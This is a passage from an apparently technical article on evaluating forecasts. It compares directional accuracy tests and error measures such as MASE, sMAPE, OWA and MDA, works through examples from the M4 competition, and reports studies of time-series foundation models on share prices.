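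If a forecaster always predicts a rise, q is 1, and the hit rate P and the expected hit rate P* both equal p, so the numerator of PT is zero. V(P) and V(P*) both equal p(1 − p) / n, so the denominator is also zero and PT is undefined. The same happens if every actual change is in the same direction.

The test compares what happens after predicted rises with what happens after predicted falls. A forecast that always predicts the same direction provides only one of these groups, so no other formula could solve this problem.

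The naive forecast has the same problem. Pesaran and Timmermann put every change that isn't a rise into one category, so a one-step naive forecast always falls into that category. The test can show whether a model's predicted directions are related to the actual ones, but it can't compare the model with the naive forecast.

### Henriksson–Merton, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Henriksson and Merton designed an earlier test for investment managers who predict whether shares will do better than a riskless investment. It adds the hit rate for actual rises to the hit rate for actual falls. In the example these are 48 / 70 = 68.6% and 18 / 30 = 60%, which add up to 128.6%. A forecaster with no skill gets a total of 100% on average. Always predicting a rise gives hit rates of 100% and 0%, and predicting rises at random 60% of the time gives 60% and 40% on average.

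To test for skill, they hold the totals in the table fixed and calculate how likely each number of correct predicted falls would be by chance. With 30 actual falls among 100 outcomes and 40 predicted falls, the probability of exactly x correct ones is

C(30, x) × C(70, 40 − x) / C(100, 40)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected number is 12, and the probability of 18 or more is 0.7%. This is the same calculation as Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables.

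A total well below 100% would also be informative, since anyone could profit by betting against a forecaster who is always wrong. Henriksson and Merton still prefer a one-tailed test, arguing that a forecaster with that much information would notice the mistake.

This argument is weaker for automated models. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, found that some foundation models, when given only 5 or 21 days of past returns, tended to rank US shares in the wrong order. This is probably because the models predicted that recent movements would continue, whereas daily returns tend to reverse. A two-tailed test would detect such errors.

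Balanced accuracy is the average of the two hit rates, or 64.3% in the example. Unlike the Pesaran–Timmermann test, it still works when the forecast is constant, and always gives such a forecast a score of 50%.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual directions when a rise counts as 1 and a fall as 0:

(0.48 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.27

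Pesaran and Timmermann show that PT is about √n times this correlation, which gives 2.67 here. A large sample can therefore make a very weak relationship statistically significant. For example, with 10,000 independent forecasts, a hit rate of 51% gives a PT of about 2 if rises and falls are equally common in both the forecasts and the outcomes.

### Overlapping horizons and serial dependence

Forecasts from nearby origins overlap, and so do forecasts for different horizons, so they are far from independent. Two 128-day forecasts made one day apart share 127 days. If the series is a random walk with normally distributed, zero-mean steps, their outcomes have the same direction 96% of the time.

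The study of 14 shares is an extreme case. Its data began in 2010, its last forecasts date from June 2016, and its test set was the final 15% of starting dates, or about 240 trading days. At the 365-day horizon, all the test forecasts for a given share therefore overlap with one another. The 97.6% accuracy mostly reflects a single period in which the market rose.

Dependence can also arise without overlap. Economic growth, for example, tends to stay high or low for several quarters. If forecasts and outcomes each have long runs in one direction, a few runs that coincide by luck can produce many hits.

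Pesaran and Timmermann measured the effect by simulating forecasts and outcomes that were unrelated to each other. A test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about 5% of such trials. The table shows how often the 1992 test found one.

| Correlation between consecutive values | 20 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
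| 0.8 | 15.3% | 23.5% | 24.6% |

With strong dependence, the test wrongly indicates skill in up to a quarter of trials, and a larger sample doesn't help. *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation* (Blaskowitz and Herwartz, 2014) reports the same problem for Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, and proposes a bootstrap, which estimates the role of chance by resampling the data.

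Pesaran and Timmermann instead regress the actual direction on the predicted direction, which gives nearly the same result as their 1992 test. Adding past values of both directions to the regression removes most of the dependence and lowers the false positive rate in the bottom row to between 5% and 7%. But the corrected test often misses weak skill. When the random inputs to the forecasts and the outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, it detected the relationship in only 13.5% of samples of 100 observations.

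The correction can change conclusions about real forecasts. Pesaran and Timmermann examined professional forecasts of US economic growth from 1992 to 2005. When they tested whether forecasters could predict if current-year growth would be above or below 3%, the statistic was 4.9 before the correction and 2.0 after it, against a 5% significance cutoff of about 3.8. The forecasters did show skill, even after the correction, when the test used four ranges of growth instead of two.

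Directional skill is still difficult to test in small samples with serial dependence. Bürgi (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts*, proposes a test for such samples. In simulations, it strikes a better balance between false positives and missed skill. Bürgi applied the new tests to survey forecasts of the euro–dollar exchange rate and found some predictive accuracy, but the forecasts did not beat a simple time-series model.

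### An apparent 80% accuracy on US shares

*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) examines a suspiciously good result from Cheung's own project. Cheung had adapted TimesFM 2.5, an earlier version of Google's foundation model, to share prices with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An early version of the adapted model appeared to get the direction right about 80% of the time, but later versions, each trained on one sector of the economy, scored closer to 50%.

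The early figure of 77.8% came from only about 45 forecasts. To check it, Cheung recreated the original conditions on a full set of shares. He trained the model on the rising market of 2014 to 2023 and tested it on 2024 to 2026. The results below are for shares the model had not seen in training.

| Trading days ahead | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting a rise | 68.4% | 62.9% | 63.6% | 70.4% |
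| Adapted model | 55.9% | 52.6% | 53.0% | 62.6% |
| Excess (percentage points) | −12.5 | −10.3 | −10.6 | −7.8 |

At 128 days, the model's 62.6% is better than a coin toss but well below the base rate of 70.4%. Cheung concludes that the original result came from the market's upward trend. The small sample probably contributed too, because the recreated model scored 15 points lower than the original's 77.8%. If 70.4% was also the base rate for the original 45 forecasts, and they were independent, always predicting a rise would have had nearly a one-in-five chance of scoring at least 77.8%.

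Cheung then ran a more careful test on shares in the technology-heavy NASDAQ-100 and the broader S&P 500. The test covered three periods of about two years each between 2020 and 2026, and the model trained only on earlier data. Cheung also excluded about a fifth of the shares in each sector from training. For these held-out shares, the next table gives the model's score minus the score from always predicting a rise, in percentage points.

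| Trading days ahead | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ-100, adapted | +3.6 | +6.1 | −2.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −8.1 |
| NASDAQ-100, unadapted | −4.7 | −0.7 | −5.3 | −1.7 | −6.2 | −1.1 | −15.1 |
| S&P 500, adapted | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| S&P 500, adapted by sector | −3.1 | −3.6 | −3.9 | +0.1 | −4.5 | −4.4 | −5.9 |
| S&P 500, unadapted | −2.4 | −2.2 | −7.4 | −2.8 | −8.0 | −5.9 | −12.5 |

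The adapted model's excess is close to zero at most horizons, and the uncertainty intervals include zero at all of them. The largest gain, 6.1 points at four days on the NASDAQ-100, does not appear on the S&P 500. Training penalized wrong directions as well as large errors, so training on error size alone does not explain the lack of skill.

Adapting the model did reduce its errors. The table shows the MAE on held-out shares, in dollars.

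| | Adapted | Unadapted | Always-up point forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 15.15 | 16.31 | 15.56 |
| NASDAQ-100 | 25.15 | 26.44 | 24.91 |

The adapted model's MAE is 7% lower than the unadapted model's on the S&P 500 and 5% lower on the NASDAQ-100. The improvement was significant under Diebold–Mariano tests in 12 of 21 comparisons on held-out S&P 500 shares but only 4 of 21 on the NASDAQ-100. Compared with the always-up point forecast, the adapted model's MAE is 2.6% lower on the S&P 500 and 1% higher on the NASDAQ-100, which Cheung calls a tie. High-priced shares influence these averages most.

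The evidence is weakest at 128 days. Cheung used separate periods instead of overlapping ones, which left few long forecasts. The significance test for direction uses only cases where the model and an always-up forecast disagreed, and the S&P 500 had 5, 5 and 20 of these in the three test periods. With five cases, even a unanimous result has a two-sided p-value of 6%, so Cheung claims no significance at this horizon. The small numbers also suggest that the model rarely predicted a fall, in which case its accuracy could hardly differ from the base rate.

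Both sets of shares contain only current members of the index and leave out companies that failed or shrank. This survivorship bias raises the base rate and makes always-up harder to beat than it would have been for an investor at the time. All the results come from a single random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if Cheung trained the model again with a different seed.

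In a larger study that avoids some of these problems, Rahimikia and colleagues tested next-day forecasts on about 18 million daily observations of US shares from 2001 to 2023, including the final returns of companies that left the stock market. TimesFM 2, the version before Cheung's, predicted the direction correctly 48.3% to 49.8% of the time, depending on how much past data it received. Fine-tuning on financial data changed this only slightly, to between 48.9% and 50.0%. CatBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 50.9% to 51.2%. These accuracies have no base rate subtracted, so the differences between the models are more informative than each model's distance from 50%.

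## Which forecast each measure rewards

Even a forecaster who knows the probability of every outcome must choose one number to report, and the best choice depends on the measure. Gneiting shows this with a simulated, very volatile asset price. An expert who knows how the price behaves always reports its true expected value, or mean, while a "pessimist" reports 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the expert has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. The expert has the higher MAE because they report the mean. An equally well-informed forecaster who reports the median, which is less than half the mean here, has an MAE of 0.86.

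Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know in advance which measure will be used, or at least which summary of their beliefs to report. Kolassa made the same point to the M4 organisers in an invited commentary, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020).

### MASE and the median

The argument for the random walk applies to any distribution. The median has the lowest expected absolute error because moving the forecast away from the median increases the error at least as often as it reduces it. MASE divides the error by the historical scale Q, which does not depend on the forecast, so the median also minimises expected MASE. When the horizon covers several periods, the best forecast for each period is the median of that period's outcomes.

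If the distribution is symmetric, the median equals the mean, but if it is skewed, the choice between them matters. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses a gamma distribution with a mean of 2, which has a long upper tail, like the sales of a product that occasionally sells far more than usual. The table adds the best forecast under sMAPE, found numerically.

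| Measure | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.00 (the mean) |
| sMAPE | 1.74 |
| MAE and MASE | 1.68 (the median) |
| MAPE | 0.69 |

The median can be a useless forecast. If a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected MASE. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, notes that such a forecast scores very well but leaves the business unhappy. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) makes the same objection to MASE for such products. M5, the competition after M4, used retail sales with many zeros. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) explains that the M5 organisers therefore replaced MASE with a measure based on squared errors.

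### How sMAPE moves the best forecast

For positive numbers, each term of sMAPE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value. We can write it as

200% × tanh(|ln y − ln f| / 2)

where ln is the natural logarithm and tanh is a curve that starts out almost straight and levels off at 1. For errors of ordinary size, the term is close to 100% × |ln y − ln f|, the absolute error in logarithms. The median minimises this too, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the outcomes.

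The best forecast under sMAPE moves away from the median because the curve levels off, so making a large miss larger adds little to the error. Suppose the outcome is 20 with probability 40%, 100 with probability 20% and 180 with probability 40%. The OWA column assumes a large collection of such series, in which every value is an independent draw from this distribution and Naive2 is the plain naive forecast.

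| Forecast | Expected MAE | Expected sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 90.7% | 1.08 |
| 100 (the median) | 64 | 76.2% | 0.88 |
| 180 | 80 | 75.4% | 0.98 |

Moving the forecast from 100 to 180 raises the sMAPE error from 133% to 160% when the outcome is 20, but lowers it from 57% to zero when the outcome is 180. Weighted by probability, the net reduction is slightly larger than the error added when the outcome is 100, so 180 is the better forecast under sMAPE. The measure can also favor a forecast below the median. If the outcomes are 10, 20 and 200 with the same three probabilities, the best forecast under sMAPE is 10, while the median is 20.

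These distributions are extreme. If the logarithms of the outcomes are normally distributed, the best forecast under sMAPE is exactly the median. If the outcomes themselves are normally distributed with a mean and median of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the best forecast is about 5.004.

Castle and colleagues found a much larger effect for a forecaster who does not know the mean and relies on the naive forecast. They took series that vary independently around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, and asked what fixed amount β would be best to add to the last value. With m = 1 and one period ahead, the error of the shifted forecast is normal with a mean of −β and a variance of 2σ². For small β, its average size grows by a factor of about

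1 + β² / (4σ²)

sMAPE divides the error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. Shifting the forecast up by β multiplies this average by 1 + β / (2μ). The factor by which the error grows, divided by this one, is lowest when β is about σ² / μ. MASE has only the error factor, so its best shift is zero.

Their simulations with σ = 1 agree:

| Mean of the series | σ² / μ | Best shift under sMAPE | Best shift under MASE |
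|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.573 | −0.006 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.198 | −0.006 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.093 | −0.006 |

The shift helps because the last value is noisy. Adding a fixed amount raises a low forecast by a larger percentage than a high one, so the forecasts move closer together in percentage terms. But the shift helps much less than forecasting the mean, μ. When μ is 5, adding 0.2 to the naive forecast lowers its sMAPE by about 1% and raises its MASE by about 1%, while forecasting 5 every time lowers the MASE by 29%.

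### What OWA inherits

OWA divides by Naive2's averages, which are the same for every entrant, so each forecast adds a fixed multiple of its sMAPE and a fixed multiple of its MASE to the total. The best forecast under OWA is therefore a compromise between the best forecast under sMAPE and the best under MASE. In the example with outcomes of 20, 100 and 180, the MASE half determines the result, and the median has the lowest OWA by a wide margin. For the naive forecast on stable data with μ = 5 and σ = 1, the best shift is about 0.1, half the best shift under sMAPE alone, and it lowers OWA from 1 to about 0.9975.

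That gain of a quarter of a percent requires no knowledge about the future. The gain would be too small to notice in most comparisons, but the two leading methods in M4 differed by less than that when Egrioglu and Fildes recalculated OWA from medians.

The choice between error measures may matter less in practice than in theory. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison, found only small discrepancies between the common ones. For most purposes, a forecaster who wants a low OWA should report the median, perhaps shaded slightly upward if the data are symmetric and vary widely relative to their level.

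### The best forecast under MDA

MDA compares the outcome with a reference value r, which under the origin definition is the last known value. Suppose for now that the outcome varies continuously, so it has no chance of equalling r, and let F(r) be the probability that it is below r. Any forecast above r is a hit if the outcome is also above r, which has probability 1 − F(r). Any forecast below r is a hit with probability F(r). Predicting a rise is therefore better when F(r) is less than 1/2, that is, when the median outcome is above r.

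A forecast's distance from r has no effect on its expected MDA. If the last value is 100 and the median outcome is 101, then forecasts of 100.01, 101 and 5,000 all have the same expected MDA. Of these, only 101 also minimises the expected absolute error.

A result in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains why the median is the best forecast under both measures. Absolute error can be split into many scores, one for every possible threshold. Each score adds a fixed penalty if the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of its threshold. A forecast of 98 and an outcome of 101 are on opposite sides of every threshold between them, a range of length 3, which is the absolute error. MDA uses only one threshold, the reference value r. If r is 100, the forecast of 98 gets the direction wrong. A forecast of 104 has the same absolute error but gets the direction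 right, because 100 is not between 101 and 104. The median has the lowest expected penalty at every threshold, including the one MDA uses.

### Why the mean can point the wrong way

The mean has no such guarantee. In the gamma example, the mean is 2 and the median is 1.68. If the last value was 1.8, forecasting the mean predicts a rise and forecasting the median predicts a fall. The outcome is below 1.8 with probability 54%, so the mean gives the right direction only 46% of the time. The mean also has a higher expected absolute error than the median, 1.08 against 1.05.

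The same thing happens whenever the last value lies between the median and the mean, which can be far apart when the data are heavily skewed. In Rostami-Tabar's log-normal example, the median is about 2.5 and the mean about 4.5.

Many models report means because of how their developers trained them. A model that minimises squared error learns the mean, and one that minimises absolute error learns the median. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the training objectives of foundation models. Of the 15 models with a disclosed forecasting objective, four use squared error or something close to it. Six others learn a set of quantiles that includes the median, so their users can report the median directly. On skewed data, a model from the first group can score worse than one from the second on both MASE and MDA, even if it has learned just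 as much about the series.

### When the median equals the last value

A forecaster who knows the distribution can therefore do as well as possible on both MASE and MDA by forecasting the median, provided it differs from the last value. On a random walk with symmetric steps and no drift, the median equals the last value, so the best forecast under MASE is the naive forecast, which scores 0% on MDA unless the scoring rule credits ties.

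Suppose the next change is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A forecaster tosses a coin and predicts a rise of cσ for heads or a fall of cσ for tails. The direction is right half the time. By symmetry, the expected error is the same for heads and tails:

σ × [2φ(c) + c × (2Φ(c) − 1)]

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and Φ is the probability of a value below c. For the naive forecast, c is zero and the expected error is 0.798σ. For c = 1, the expected error is 1.167σ, 1.46 times as large. The table gives results for other values of c.

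| Size of the predicted change (in standard deviations) | MAE relative to the naive forecast | Expected MDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive forecast) | 1 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1.00005 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.53 | 50% |

A coin toss with no information about the future thus scores 50 percentage points higher on MDA than the best available forecast. If the toss shifts the forecast by one standard deviation, the error is 46% larger. But a tiny shift gains the same 50 points with almost no increase in error, because a shift of c standard deviations raises the error by a fraction of only about c² / 2. Shifting the forecast up reduces the error by the full amount of the shift if the series rises past the new forecast, and increases it by the same amount if the series falls. These effects almost cancel, and the small net increase comes from the rare outcomes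 that land between the old forecast and the new one.

The worked example shows how arbitrary the result can be for a single series. Changing the naive forecast from 100 to 100.01 lowers its MAE from 1.75 to 1.74 and raises its MDA from 0/4 to 4/4. Changing it to 99.99 instead gives an MAE of 1.76 and leaves its MDA at 0/4.

A tolerance for rounding errors, such as the 0.000001 in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, doesn't prevent this, since the nudge only has to be slightly larger. Counting a predicted "no change" as half a hit would prevent it. The naive forecast would then score 50% on a series without ties, the same as a coin toss, so nobody could gain by nudging it. The excess over the base rate and the Pesaran–Timmermann test also show that random nudges have no skill, but neither gives the naive forecast fair credit.

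### When many values don't change

Some series, such as posted prices or monthly counts of rare events, often stay exactly the same from one period to the next, so the outcome can be a rise, a fall or no change. If MDA counts a hit whenever the predicted and actual changes have the same sign, the best forecast is the most probable of the three. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) states the general rule that the mode, or most probable value, is the best forecast when every miss carries the same penalty.

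The median equals the last value whenever neither a rise nor a fall has a probability above 1/2. Suppose a rise has probability 40%, no change 25% and a fall 35%. The median is then "no change", which is right 25% of the time, while predicting a rise is right 40% of the time. MASE therefore favours "no change" and MDA favours a rise, even though MDA counts a correct "no change" as a hit.

Again, avoiding the conflict adds little error. Raising the forecast above the last value by a small amount d reduces the error by d in 40% of cases and increases it by d in the other 60%, so the expected error grows by only 0.2d. If "no change" has a probability above 1/2, the naive forecast is best on both measures under this scoring rule, so they don't conflict. Under a rule that treats all ties as misses, the naive forecast would still score 0% on directional accuracy.

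### A score that combines size and direction

A measure that rewards the right direction can favor a naive forecast, even though such a forecast scores badly on MDA. This happened in the ViEWS competition, which asked for forecasts of the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths from armed conflict in Africa. One of its main measures, TADDA, adds a penalty to the absolute error if the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of a tolerance band around zero. The penalty is the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band, which was set at about a 5% change in deaths.

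None of the submitted models beat the no-change forecast on TADDA. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, explain why. A forecast of zero is always inside the band, so it never incurs the penalty, and a forecast just outside the band incurs only a small one. Forecasters therefore have a reason to forecast values close to zero unless they are confident of the direction. The best forecast lies above the band only if the probability of a rise beyond it exceeds a threshold, which is between 1/2 and 2/3 depending on the probability of a fall.

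In one example of a skewed distribution, the mean is 0.167 and the median is 0.120, but the best forecast under TADDA is about 0.060. Forecasting the mean gives an expected score of 0.219, which is worse than the 0.216 from forecasting zero. Most entrants had tuned their models for mean squared error, so they were trying to forecast the mean.

Bracher and colleagues then built a simple model from the last nine months of data and derived a forecast designed for TADDA. The table compares this forecast with the competition's combined forecast and the no-change forecast. Lower scores are better.

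| | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast from ViEWS | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| No-change forecast | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| Forecast designed for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

Each of the two designed forecasts does best on the measure it was built for. The no-change forecast also had an advantage because 72% of the actual changes were exactly zero. The competition's judges decided to rely mainly on mean squared error because they did not want a measure that favoured models close to "no change".

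Bracher and colleagues advise that organisers who use several measures should choose ones with the same best forecast, so that entrants have a clear aim. MASE and MDA meet this condition when there are no ties. If mean squared error were added, the set would meet it only if the outcomes were symmetrically distributed.

### Right direction, wrong size

Real forecasters have to estimate the distribution, and many conflicts between OWA and MDA arise because a model estimates the direction of a change well but its size badly. The trend model in the worked example predicted rises of 4, 6, 7 and 8, which were far too large. Halving them gives forecasts of 102, 103, 103.5 and 104. The MAE then falls from 4.5 to 1.375, below the naive forecast's 1.75, and the OWA falls from 2.53 to 0.78, while the MDA under the origin definition stays at 4/4.

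Shrinking predicted changes often helps in practice too, when forecasters can't choose the right correction in hindsight. Castle and colleagues put damping trends and growth rates first in their list of forecasting principles. The Theta method, which had the best sMAPE in M3, halves the estimated trend.

How much to shrink a forecast depends on how predictable the series is. Wan and colleagues noticed that foundation models' forecasts of hourly returns for 1,000 US shares were almost flat. This is partly because little about these returns is predictable. If we rescale a forecast to minimise its squared error, the ratio of its standard deviation to that of the outcomes equals the absolute value of the correlation between forecast and outcomes. When the predictable part of a return has 1% of the variance of the unpredictable part, no forecast can have a correlation above about 0.10, so a well-scaled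 forecast varies at most a tenth as much as the returns. If the unpredictable part is symmetric, the mean and the median are the same, so training on absolute error instead would not make the best forecasts larger.

For normally distributed forecasts and outcomes with means of zero and a correlation of r, the chance of getting the direction right is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With r = 0.1, mean directional accuracy is 53.2%, regardless of the scale of the forecasts. If the forecasts vary *a* times as much as the outcomes, the MAE is √(1 + *a*² − 2*a*r) times that of a forecast of zero, which is the naive forecast when the outcomes are price changes.

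| Spread of forecasts relative to outcomes (a) | MAE relative to the naive forecast | MDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive forecast) | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 53.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 53.2% |
| 1 | 1.34 | 53.2% |
| 20 | 19.9 | 53.2% |

All the forecasts below the first row contain the same information. The best of them improves on the naive forecast's error by only half a percent, so a small mistake in scale is enough to erase the advantage. Forecasts as badly scaled as those in the last row can occur in practice. When Wan and colleagues trained models purely to maximise the correlation between forecasts and returns across shares, the forecasts varied more than 20 times as much as the returns. Their proposed remedy combines correlation with squared error and keeps the spread of the forecasts close to that of the returns. But with a correlation of 0.1, forecasts that vary as much as the returns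 would still have an MAE about a third higher than the naive forecast's.

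## How the naive forecast's rank reverses: evidence from M4 and financial series

In theory, a naive forecast can be hard to beat on OWA and still come last on MDA. We can check this because Chatigny and colleagues calculated both measures for the same forecasts on all 100,000 M4 series. They used the origin definition of MDA, which measures changes from the last known value, and counted a correct forecast of no change as a hit. The table lists the methods from lowest to highest OWA.

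| Method | How it forecasts | OWA | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | Combines many neural networks, each trained on thousands of series | 0.793 | 64.6% |
| Smyl's method | Combines exponential smoothing with a neural network | 0.821 | 63.2% |
| FFORMA | Weights nine standard methods | 0.838 | 63.7% |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | Weights several statistical methods | 0.841 | 62.6% |
| Theta | Adds half the estimated trend to a smoothed level | 0.897 | 61.7% |
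| Comb | Averages three kinds of exponential smoothing | 0.898 | 61.3% |
| ARIMA | Uses past changes and past errors | 0.903 | 53.8% |
| Damped trend | Adds a trend that fades with the horizon | 0.907 | 61.1% |
| ETS | Picks a type of exponential smoothing for each series | 0.908 | 48.6% |
| Holt's method | Adds the full estimated trend to a smoothed level | 0.971 | 61.7% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | Projects a smoothed level with no trend | 0.975 | 35.3% |
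| Naive2 | Repeats the last value, adjusted for the season | 1.000 | 33.1% |
| Naive forecast | Repeats the last value | 1.058 | 3.2% |
| Seasonal naive forecast | Repeats the last value from the same season | 1.078 | 42.7% |
| Recurrent neural network (RNN) | Trains a simple network on one series at a time | 1.482 | 59.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | Trains a simple network on one series at a time | 1.642 | 60.6% |

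The biggest reversal is between the naive forecast and the two simple neural networks in the last rows. The MLP's OWA is 55% higher than the naive forecast's, and the RNN's is 40% higher. On MDA, both networks score about 60%, while the naive forecast comes last at 3.2%. The networks also beat ARIMA and ETS on MDA, although their OWAs are far worse.

The networks did badly even on typical series, so their high OWAs don't just reflect a few disastrous forecasts, which could have inflated the scores because OWA uses means. Chatigny and colleagues found that the naive forecast had a MASE below 1 on 40% of the series, compared with 28% for the RNN and 27% for the MLP.

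The networks' 60% is hard to judge because the table gives no base rate. Many M4 series are economic data that tend to grow, so a rule that always predicts a rise might score about as well. The naive forecast's 3.2% doesn't show that it forecasts poorly, since it predicts no change and is counted correct only when the outcome equals the last value. Adding a tiny amount to each forecast would raise its score to the share of outcomes that rose.

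### Directions that come from seasonality

Naive2 has no trend, but it scores 33.1% because its seasonal adjustment moves the forecast away from the last value. In the earlier shop example, the last value is 10 and Naive2 forecasts 16, 32, 22 and 10, which is three rises and one "no change".

Naive2 still predicts no change in many cases. It matches the naive forecast on yearly, weekly and daily series, which make up 28% of M4, and on any other series that fails the seasonality test. Even on a seasonal series, it repeats the last value whenever the horizon is a whole number of cycles. If about 60% of its predicted directions were right, a score of 33.1% would mean it predicted a direction in only about half of all cases.

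The seasonal naive forecast predicts a direction more often because it doesn't depend on a test. Its OWA is about 2% worse than the plain naive forecast's, but its MDA is almost 40 points higher, so the ranking of these two simple methods also reverses between the measures.

The seasonal naive method gets some directions wrong. Suppose quarterly sales rise steadily from 100 to 102, 104 and 106. The method forecasts the same four values for the next year, which amounts to three falls and one "no change" compared with the last value, 106. If sales keep rising, all four directions are wrong. The method gets the direction right when the seasonal swings are larger than a year's growth.

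On quarterly, monthly and hourly series, the seasonal naive forecast can differ from the last value unless the horizon is a whole number of seasonal cycles. Forecasts that can differ make up 64% of the total if every series has the same weight, or 77% if every forecast does. Given the overall score of 42.7%, we estimate that the seasonal naive forecast got the direction right in roughly 55% to 65% of these cases.

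### Does a lagging level explain the score of simple exponential smoothing?

Simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method have almost the same OWA, 0.975 and 0.971, but their MDAs are 35.3% and 61.7%. One possible explanation is that a smoothed level lags behind a rising series. The method updates its level with the formula

level(T) = α × y(T) + (1 − α) × level(T − 1)

and forecasts this level for every horizon. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and the method chooses it to fit the history. If the series rises by b each period, the level ends up below the last value by

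b × (1 − α) / α

For example, if a series rises by 2 each period and α is 0.5, the forecast is 2 below the last value, so it predicts a fall even though the series has only risen. Holt's method avoids this by estimating the trend and adding it to the forecast.

The lag probably explains only a small part of the low score. When α is close to 1, the level is almost the same as the last value, and the method makes no directional prediction. The M4 organisers seasonally adjusted the data for simple exponential smoothing in the same way as for Naive2, so the two methods are identical when α = 1. Their MDAs differ by only 2.2 points. Suppose Naive2 predicts no change in half of all cases, as estimated above. If simple exponential smoothing had predicted a direction in all of these, it would have been right less than 10% of the time. A lag alone is unlikely to produce so few correct predictions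 unless nearly every series kept rising or falling.

A second data set supports this reading. Chatigny and colleagues also tested forecasts of 321 US funds, market indexes, exchange rates and other financial series. Simple exponential smoothing had an OWA between 1.000 and 1.001, practically the same as the naive forecast's. Its MDA was 9.3% on daily data, 5.2% on weekly data and 2.9% on monthly data. If every forecast had predicted a rise or a fall, more than 90% would have been wrong about the direction. Most of the forecasts much more likely equalled the last value, at least after rounding.

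The same effect appears in ETS, a more accurate method. For each series, ETS selects a model with or without a trend, and without one, only seasonality or the lag gives its forecasts a direction. ETS beats Holt's method, which always includes a trend, by 6% on OWA but trails it by 13 points on MDA. Leaving out a weak trend can reduce the average error, while MDA rewards even a weak guess at the direction.

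The M4 organisers published the forecasts, so these indirect arguments are unnecessary. Counting how often simple exponential smoothing predicted a rise, a fall or no change would show how much the lag matters.

### How far the two rankings agree

Despite these reversals, most methods in the M4 table rank similarly on both measures. The four methods with the lowest OWAs also have the four highest MDAs, between 62.6% and 64.6%. Among the 15 methods other than N-BEATS, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without the two simple neural networks, it is 0.89.

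This agreement makes sense because a method that estimates trends and seasonal patterns well tends to get both the size and the direction of changes right. The exceptions are mainly methods that often predict no change and methods that predict the right direction but get the size badly wrong.

MDA also separates the leading methods less clearly than OWA does. N-BEATS has an OWA 12% lower than Theta's, but its MDA is only 3 points higher. The extra accuracy also takes much more computing time. Theta took about 7 minutes to forecast all of M4, while training the most accurate version of N-BEATS took about 13 days on a single graphics processor.

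*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found small discrepancies between percentage, relative and scaled error measures, all of which depend on the size of the error. This suggests that replacing OWA with MASE would usually leave a ranking much the same, but it doesn't imply that replacing OWA with MDA would.

### What neural networks have achieved since 2018

The M4 organisers supplied the MLP and RNN as benchmarks in 2018. They removed the trend and seasonality from each series, then trained a separate network on what was left. Many M4 series have only a few dozen values, which is very little data for training a network.

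Competitors' networks also did poorly at the time. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reported that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, the average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. Smyl's hybrid method had an average sMAPE almost 10% lower than Comb's.

N-BEATS, a pure neural method, came after the competition. It trains each network on all the series of one frequency, so that patterns learned from one series can help forecast another, and takes the median of many networks' forecasts. Its developers reported an OWA of 0.795, and Chatigny and colleagues got 0.793 when they reran it. Its developers had an advantage over the original entrants because the M4 test data were already public.

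The OWA of N-BEATS is less than half the MLP's, but its MDA is only 4 points higher, so most of the improvement was in the size of the predicted changes. The 2018 reversal reflects how those particular networks were trained, so it doesn't show that neural networks in general predict direction well and size badly.

By 2026, pretrained models such as TimesFM-3 could forecast M4 series well without training on each one. But more complex models don't always improve on simple ones. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that the standard tests for neural forecasting rely too heavily on data with strong, regular cycles. Older statistical methods can capture these cycles and often match deep networks on such data. Saqur and colleagues want every new deep-learning paper to include simple baselines suited to the data.

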